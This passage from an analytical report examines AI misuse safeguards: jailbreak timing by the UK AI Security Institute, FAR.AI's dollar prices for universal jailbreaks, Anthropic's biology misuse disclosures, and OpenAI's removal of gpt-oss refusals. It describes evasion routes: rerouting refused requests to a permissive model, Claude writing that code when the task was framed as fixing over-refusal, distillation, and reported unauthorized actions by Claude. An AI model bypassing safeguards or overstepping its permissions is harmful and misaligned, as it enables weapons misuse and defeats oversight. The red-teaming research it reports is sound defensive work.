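Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so an average over all traffic understates the increase for chemists. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after checking by hand that their organisation is legitimate and keeps its information secure, which adds a staff cost to the computing cost.

Staff are probably the largest cost. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported in November that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and that more than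 100 others were to follow. Much of this work has nothing to do with classifiers, but if only 20 of these people worked on them, at an assumed $500,000 a year each, they would cost $10 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic paid participants in the first red-team test and the public challenge a total of $150,000.

### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first tied a release to these defences in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under the policy's third level, which covers misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

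The classifiers made Claude harder to jailbreak. Anthropic planned to use monitoring and bounties to catch the jailbreaks that still got through, and to improve the defences using what it caught. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described the extra computation as "moderate".

The decision was precautionary. The 2025 safeguards mostly targeted novices trying to recreate known weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its tests had clearly shown Opus 4 to be well below the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a much wider range of biology, including work with legitimate uses.

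### The September 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no earlier disclosure of this kind by a private company. It withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, and did not claim that they meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose to be cautious.

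In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated after the block and found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a type of service in which the provider keeps no record of the content.

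The classifier stopped the request and led investigators to a much larger operation. The ban that followed was less effective. The operator returned within days and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. This is an example of Varian's weakest link, since the block on Claude protected the public only to the extent that the competitor's model was less useful.

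In the second case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, over thousands of messages. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher did all of it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical. If so, the classifiers reduced the uplift the researcher received, even though they did not stop the work.

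The classifiers did not block the work in the third case and did little to impede it in the last two. In the third case, a customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, which the rules allow, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In the last two cases, the researchers were redesigning toxins and venoms, largely with medical aims. Anthropic says the classifiers let this through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons of mass harm. It banned the last two researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, which it could establish without knowing what the toxins were for.

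All five cases involved working scientists, and the argument from many steps is weakest against them. They needed a literature search, a data analysis or a draft, and each request could pass as ordinary research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't prevent the harm from such work without also blocking its benefits, and that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting is also a safeguard that someone could break with money or effort, by buying or stealing a trusted account.

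Detection covered more than prevention did, because investigators could consider who was asking, from where, and over how many weeks, while a classifier judges one exchange. But by the time Anthropic detects such a pattern and bans the user, the user already has the drafts. The disclosure also can't show how much Anthropic missed. One search through 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Customers of the first platform continued to reach Claude through services that keep no records.

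The same disclosure describes how distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, can get around the classifiers without a jailbreak for weapons questions. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using Claude's reasoning to train Qwen models. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects, and the safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models. But if the finding is right, some of the dangerous abilities that the classifiers restrict can end up in weights that anyone may download, even if no one steals Claude's weights.

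### The release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. In a passage on misuse, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

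Press reports partly merged this pause with another decision in the essay. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. That delay has a set date, which Anthropic may extend in January, whereas the pause on general release depends on the classifiers getting better.

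In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The pause applies this reasoning to Anthropic's own products. While it lasts, the company earns nothing from general sales of models it has already paid to train, a cost that none of the computation figures include. Amodei called such delays costly and said of the training delay that six weeks is "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed unworried. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, although the essay also contained other news.

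Anthropic could have released the models and improved the classifiers later, since an update to a closed service reaches every user at once. It chose to wait, which suggests that for its most capable models it was unwilling to rely on fixing the classifiers after people began attacking them.

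## The UK AI Security Institute's timed attacks

Anthropic ran and graded its own tests of Claude, so the results are hard to compare with those for other companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, attacks models from several developers and records how long its experts need to break each one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives some of these times without naming the models, because AISI wanted to describe trends rather than rank products. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

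### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's main comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. Finding one for the first system took 10 minutes, because the expert could use a weakness that was already public. Finding one for the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new, more complex attack. AISI reports success rates of 98% for the first jailbreak and 89% for the second.

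An attack counted as successful if the model complied with a large share of the harmful requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. Compliance doesn't show that an answer is correct or that a novice could follow it. But AISI says its jailbreaks generally extract information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. So the attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that made Claude much worse at science questions are not typical of the jailbreaks a skilled attacker ends up with.

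The second test took about forty times as long partly because the expert had to find an attack, rather than apply one that somebody else had found. If someone published the second attack and the developer failed to patch it, the next attacker might also need only minutes. The seven hours are a one-time effort, and they protect the system only while the developer keeps up with attacks that become public.

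AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Its experts had been attacking leading models for two years and knew which methods were worth trying. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for an attacker's time, the second break cost a little over $700, so the obstacle is finding someone with the skill. Software may replace some of that skill. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

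Each attack time comes from one team's work on one system, and a different expert might have been luckier or slower. Xander Davies of AISI, presenting the same results in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

### Developers, requests and access

AISI made three more comparisons, each varying one thing. Davies supplied the longer time in the first row.

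| What differed | Quicker break | Slower break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |
| Kind of request, on the same model | 10 minutes, not biological | 5 hours, biological | 30 |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes, open | 5 hours, closed and well defended | 15 |

AISI attributes the difference between developers mainly to how much work each company had put into its defences and which of its products got the best ones. The second factor mattered in the bird flu case that Anthropic disclosed, where the researcher used the company's weaker models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) later reported that FAR.AI's dollar prices for breaking four closed models varied even more, by over a hundredfold.

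Attack times differ between kinds of request because developers often build classifiers for particular subjects. A subject with few harmless uses is also easier to block without annoying customers. Coverage was uneven even within a protected subject, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies thinks this explains why a new model can look robust in its developer's own safety report while people on social media quickly post harmful answers from it. It also means that no single time describes how hard a model is to break. An attacker who wants help with fraud may need a thirtieth of the time that an attacker interested in viruses needs with the same model.

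In the third comparison, breaking the open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for non-biological requests on a model with strong biological defences and 30 minutes for the developer with weaker defences. Keeping the weights private lets a developer run good classifiers, but it adds little protection if the developer doesn't run them. For an attacker who needs only one session, a poorly defended closed model is about as easy to break as an open-weight one, though only the closed model's developer can patch the break afterwards.

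### Capability and effort

Davies recalled that some people in the field used to believe safeguards would improve by themselves as models became more capable, since a model that understands what a user is up to should be harder to trick. AISI checked this with data from a public contest it had run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked models from six developers. It compared each model's resistance to the attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

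More capable models were slightly more robust, but the relationship was weak. A straight-line relationship with capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret inputs that the weaker classifier guarding it cannot.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. The R² figure alone can't establish this. It suggests that capability is not the main cause, but GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and AISI did not publish what any developer had spent. The comparison between requests is better evidence, because both kinds went to the same model, so capability can't explain the thirtyfold difference in attack time. Some of that difference may arise because biology is an easier subject to safeguard,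 but building those safeguards still took effort from the developer.

### Times from 2026

Some of AISI's later results appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final version worked because OpenAI had sent it a wrongly configured one.

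Six hours is close to how long the best biological safeguards held in 2025. That year, AISI needed only 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against non-biological requests. OpenAI seems to have extended serious protection from biology to a second subject, though the tests involved different requests and possibly different models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives a less exact result. AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. An outsider would probably have needed longer, because AISI had help that included the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and immediate feedback on the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

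OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, the searches would cost about $1 million, compared with $600 for six hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. With the best jailbreak they found, the model initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

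OpenAI published no AISI time for breaking the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red teams found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches, which could use the model's private reasoning and the company's internal rules, did find new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

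Refusal training improved greatly between these two models. Without any classifiers, Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of attacks seeking the most dangerous biological help, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation, refused 10.3%. OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the gain. In a separate test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

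Davies warned in 2025 that attackers had responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated methods, and predicted that attacks would keep getting more complex. The 2026 results fit that prediction, since AISI was still breaking heavily defended models within hours in July.

### The adaptation buffer

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Better algorithms and more efficient computing keep lowering the cost of building a model with any given ability. Many developers will later be able to offer abilities that only the leading companies can offer today, and it is very hard to ensure that all of them safeguard those abilities against misuse.

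Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which malicious people can use an AI ability. AISI calls the delay an adaptation buffer, a term it credits to a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, who works on AI policy. The buffer begins when defenders know about the ability or see it coming, and ends when malicious people can use it in practice. During that time, defenders can put the ability to good use, governments can strengthen their rules, and society can prepare.

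The arrival of an equally capable open-weight model ends or nearly ends the buffer, because its safeguards are so easy to remove. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI measured how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. It gave two of them, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and also had them attack simulated computer networks. One of these networks requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

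| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

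AISI concludes from the results for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts more trust in the short tasks than in the simulated networks, of which it had only a few. The networks also had no human defenders or security software.

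Other estimates of the lag are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months. AISI's 2025 report put the lag in general ability at 4 months on one set of tests and 8 months on another. AISI and its American counterpart later found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, also trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

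If these figures are right, a closed model's safeguards can delay misuse of any one ability only until attackers can get it from an open-weight model instead. Safeguards that fail within a day of release provide almost none of that delay, while those that hold for seven months provide nearly all of it. Holding for five years would add little more. But the leading models keep gaining abilities, so the developer has something new to protect with each release.

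Running costs will not extend the buffer by much. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests.

The lag could be longer for the newest abilities, because AISI could only measure it for closed models that an open-weight model had already matched. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro had matched them by July. AISI says its results do not predict whether future open-weight models will repeat those jumps, and it warns against applying the figures to other subjects. The 10-minute and seven-hour tests concerned biology, for which AISI has not published a comparable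 lag.

A developer can also lengthen the useful part of the buffer by giving defenders a new ability before anyone else has it. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for vetted security organisations. Daybreak allows tasks such as writing a working demonstration of a software flaw, which helps defenders decide what to repair first but would help an intruder just as much. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks for ordinary users and 92% for members.

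## FAR.AI's dollar prices for breaking four closed models

Most of AISI's attack times are for unnamed models. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four named closed models and estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. *AI Security Leaderboard* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

### The experiment

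FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team took a sample. It assembled 1,000 attack variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model.

FAR.AI used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little or no innocent use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. When FAR.AI sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Claude never gave a harmful answer, GPT and Gemini each gave harmful answers to one request, and Grok gave them to 15.

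Trying every variant on every request with all four models would have taken more than two million requests, so FAR.AI tested in three rounds. Variants that succeeded on at least four of eight requests in a domain went on to a second round of 24 new requests. Those that succeeded on at least 12 of these were then tested on all 72 requests. A variant that succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. A variant that works on 75% of requests would fail the first round less than 3% of the time if its successes were independent, so this short round discarded few good variants.

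An automated grader checked whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful detail. FAR.AI compared the grader's results with human judgements of 600 answers. The grader wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the published counts are probably too low. If those errors were spread evenly, a variant that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal.

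### Two weak models and two strong ones

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

These counts include every variant that was universal in at least one domain. The expert's choices succeeded 77% of the time on Grok, compared with 6.3% for random ones, and 46% of the time on Gemini, compared with 1.8%. The expert's choices did best in the domains where random variants also worked, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

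Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had also withstood all 1,500 variants. Grok had improved only in biology, where the expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

The next table gives FAR.AI's price for each domain, calculated by a more elaborate method than the averages above. FAR.AI also sent the technical requests without a jailbreak, and the table shows how many of these the provider blocked before the model began to answer.

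| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, price | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, blocked | 38.9% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, price | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both companies filter biology most heavily, and it is the only subject in which random search found nothing. This fits AISI's finding that developers defend some subjects much better than others. Defences other than blocking requests in advance also work. OpenAI blocked just 2.8% of the technical chemical requests this way, and GPT-5.6 Sol still yielded no universal jailbreak for chemistry.

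The biology result is weaker than it looks, because the grader missed a third of the successful biological attacks in the human check. A jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. Ten variants still reached it on Grok 4.3, but some others may have failed only because of the grader.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The averages of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are what FAR.AI spent on testing each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,650, or $3.65 for each of the 1,000 variants tested. About 1 in 16 worked, so an attacker would need about 16 tries to find one. For Gemini, 18 in 1,000 worked, so an attacker would need about 56 tries at $5 each. Gemini's average is higher mostly because attacks worked less often, and partly because each test cost more.

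FAR.AI considers this average too simple, because a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and ten slight variations on one idea aren't ten separate weaknesses. Its second method imagines an attacker who is careful with money. He picks variants at random and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, he tests the variant on more requests, up to 103 in all, and he stops when one proves reliable. In slightly simplified notation, his expected cost is

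cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

where c is the average price of a request and s is the share of variants that survive the first eight. V is the number of variants in the pool and W the number expected to pass both tests, so V / W is how many he has to try. D is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful variants have nothing distinctive in common, and it grows as they share more techniques.

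The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. It is the smallest test size that gives at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a variant whose true success rate is 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%.

Suppose a request costs 5 cents, a tenth of the variants survive the short test (the first eight requests), one in 50 is universal, and D is 2 (all invented figures). The attacker makes an average of 17.5 requests per variant and pays $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50. Giving every variant the full test would cost $515. In FAR.AI's own figures, skipping the short test similarly raises the price range for Grok from $102–$206 to $719–$954.

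The correction for duplicates is debatable, because someone who tries variants at random will find a working one just as quickly if the working ones are similar. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten near-identical jailbreaks with one fix.

The two methods also differ on which of Grok's domains is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyber the weakest, with a simple average of $24. Under the second method, Grok's cheapest domain is chemical, at $102, and cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains where random search found a universal jailbreak. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates. The ranking of the models is more reliable than any single price. When FAR.AI varied the settings of its formula, Grok was always the cheapest to break, with Gemini next, but the dollar amounts varied widely. Gemini's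 median price across the five domains ranged from $285 to $3,300, depending on how many requests the short test used.

### What zero successes in 1,000 can show

FAR.AI had no successes against Claude and GPT, so it can only give a lower bound on the price of breaking them. If a share p of all possible variants worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. So FAR.AI can be 95% confident that no more than three in 1,000 work, which means an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average. The true share could be zero, in which case this kind of search would never succeed.

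FAR.AI estimates that the 333 tries would cost at least $14,200 per domain. That is about $43 per variant, roughly ten times what it spent per variant on Grok or Gemini. This minimum seems to include the full 103-request test for every variant, because FAR.AI gives the same figure for an attacker who runs the short test first and one who skips it. An attacker who gave up on each failing variant after eight requests would pay 8/103 as much, or about $1,100.

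With a bound of $1,100, the experiment establishes a gap of only about five- to elevenfold between Grok and the two strongest models, while FAR.AI's headline claim is that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold. The real gap could be far larger, since nobody knows how much more a successful search would cost. The bound also can't be used to rank the strong results, because it is $14,200 in all 12 combinations of model and domain where random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini.

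The lower bound also applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did, because a better method can break a model for much less. AISI, with inside information, repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours. At $100 an hour, even ten hours of an expert's time would cost $1,000.

### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its toolkit. Its prices cover access to the models but not the work of collecting 67 techniques, writing software to combine them, and building a grader. At $100 an hour, $58 would pay for 35 minutes of that work. Attackers could share the fixed cost of a toolkit, and if somebody published a similar one, everyone else's costs would fall towards FAR.AI's figures. FAR.AI showed the developers the full results before publication and left the details of the successful attacks out of the public version.

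The test also excludes adaptive attacks, which change after each refusal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, based on an interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, explains that the organisation deliberately did not set the hardest possible test. Adaptive attacks cost more because each needs a long series of requests to the live model, but they can succeed where fixed ones fail. Excluding them makes little difference to the price of a model that breaks for $58, but for Claude and GPT it omits the attacks that a determined opponent would be most likely to use.

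A real attacker could also lose his account. FAR.AI first tried each variant on 40 requests, eight in each domain. For 16 variants, that is 640 requests for help with weapons or hacking, all visible to the provider. If the provider closed an account after every 50 such requests and each new account cost $20 to set up (invented figures), the attacker would need 13 accounts. The extra $260 would be more than four times the original price. A provider with weak refusals could therefore raise the cost of this kind of search by monitoring its logs and closing accounts, without retraining the model.

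### Do jailbroken models give worse answers?

FAR.AI's grader checked whether an answer was relevant and detailed, but not whether it was true. Earlier research had found that some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. In a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues, the loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. A $58 jailbreak would be worth little to an attacker if it badly impaired the model's reasoning.

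Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy five of Anthropic's Claude models lose when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty hunters and professional red teams. They used harmless biology questions so that they could compare a model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. More capable models seem to be less affected by the complications that a jailbreak adds to a question.

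To get the same number of correct answers, an attacker would have to ask Haiku about 1.5 times as many questions as without the jailbreak, and Opus 1.08 times as many. The difference is larger in long tasks. If a job needs ten correct answers in a row and errors are independent, the jailbreak leaves Haiku with 1.8% of its normal chance of finishing and Opus with 45%.

The loss in performance is still larger on difficult work. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary trial on a many-step task that the model had to carry out by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%. The loss may therefore remain substantial on the long projects that worry developers most.

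The strongest attack in the study, AISI's automated technique, avoided most of this loss, reducing Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers. Other jailbreaks that often evaded the classifiers reduced the models' accuracy more, in some cases by about a third.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. Their conclusion is more credible because all four work for Anthropic, which would benefit if the tax were large. But they tested only Claude models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Nobody has published a measurement of the tax for the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found on Grok and Gemini.

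### Pricing attacks in computation

FAR.AI's prices depend on what providers charge. If SpaceXAI halved its fees, breaking Grok would cost half as much, even though its safeguards hadn't changed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., June 2026) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead. It measures the average amount of computation an attack has used by the time it gets 50% of harmful requests answered. The paper counts roughly two operations per weight for each token a model processes, and includes any other models that the attack uses.

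They tried three kinds of attack on ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, allowing ten attempts per request. The attack that needed the least computation succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with half a billion weights, and on 94% of requests to the version with 7 billion. Despite these similar rates, reaching 50% success took 8.2 trillion operations on the smaller model and 22.8 trillion on the larger one. For the attack that needed the most computation, the figure rose from 20 trillion to 400 trillion. An attacker who can choose would still use the first attack, so the larger model takes only about three times as much computation to break.

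Extra safety training made Qwen3 slightly more expensive to break with the cheapest attack, but easier to break with the most expensive one. The cost of breaking the version with extra training varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment the most expensive and cybercrime the cheapest.

At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for a modern chip, 22.8 trillion operations take 0.06 seconds and cost less than a hundredth of a cent. In practice, the cheaper attacks needed half an hour to an hour of chip time for 200 requests, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The chip was less powerful and some requests used all ten attempts, but these differences don't fully explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Operation counts are therefore useful for comparing attacks but a poor basis for estimating a budget.

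An outsider needs the number of weights to count the operations, and most developers of closed models keep that number secret. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test any closed frontier model. Dollar prices are easier to obtain for closed models, since the provider sends a bill.

A single price also combines things that a defender may want to know separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as security teams already score software flaws (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, November 2026). Under this scheme, a $58 jailbreak that yields little of use could rank below a $5,000 one that unlocks everything a model can do.

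### Choosing the weakest model

If one model refuses an attacker, he can try another. If the four models were equally useful to him, he would pay the lowest of the four prices, $58. Making Grok as secure as Claude would raise that lowest price to $278, and raising it further would require improving Gemini too. Improving Gemini alone would leave it at $58. Extra spending on safeguards therefore does the most good at the company with the weakest ones.

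The models aren't equally useful, however, so the price that matters to an attacker is the lowest among the models capable of his task. Grok's price is irrelevant if only Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could help him. The strongest developers' safeguards protect the abilities that only their models have, for as long as that lead lasts. An attacker who tries several models also exposes himself to several providers. FAR.AI describes a race in which he finds a weak model, gives up, or attracts enough attention to get caught.

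FAR.AI wants to raise the lowest price with what it calls a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably produces dangerous help in the five domains. A model that fails has weaknesses that competitors have shown how to fix, since each required defence is already in use at another company. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the standard's first version doesn't cover adaptive attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, or use the results to decide which models to test most thoroughly. Meeting it may take time, because the best safeguards in the experiment took more than a year to develop.

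Newer models still differ widely in how hard they are to break. In a public contest in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded a break in 0.3% of attempts on the most resistant of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% on the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In Gray Swan's separate tests of chemical and biological misuse, attacks succeeded 5.7% and 6.2% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% and 2.9% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates count single successes, which are much easier to get than universal jailbreaks, so they can't be converted into prices comparable to FAR.AI's.

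FAR.AI's researchers also had to look for models that would do the work their experiment required. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek's V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests. They used open-weight models to rate them because the closed models often refused to give ratings.

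## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

The provider of a closed model can keep making it harder to break. When anyone can download a model's weights, removing its refusals costs so little that the developer may as well assume someone will do it. The important question before release is therefore how much the model can do without them. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on August 5, 2025.

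Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran the test at OpenAI on the larger gpt-oss model and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those rates apply only to the published version, and a determined attacker will use a modified one.

### The simulated attacker

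OpenAI used its own training system to attack gpt-oss. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, $1 million to $10 million. Such an attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

The two are close in monetary cost. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum, although it excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

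Wallace and colleagues first trained away the model's refusals, which brought the refusal rate close to 0% without reducing general ability. They then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology relevant to weapons, and another in hacking. Both copies were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. They trained the biology copy to search the web as it worked, and the hacking copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed program.

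OpenAI tested whether either copy reached "High", a danger level in the company's safety rules. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the copies with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, so it ran the same tests on DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

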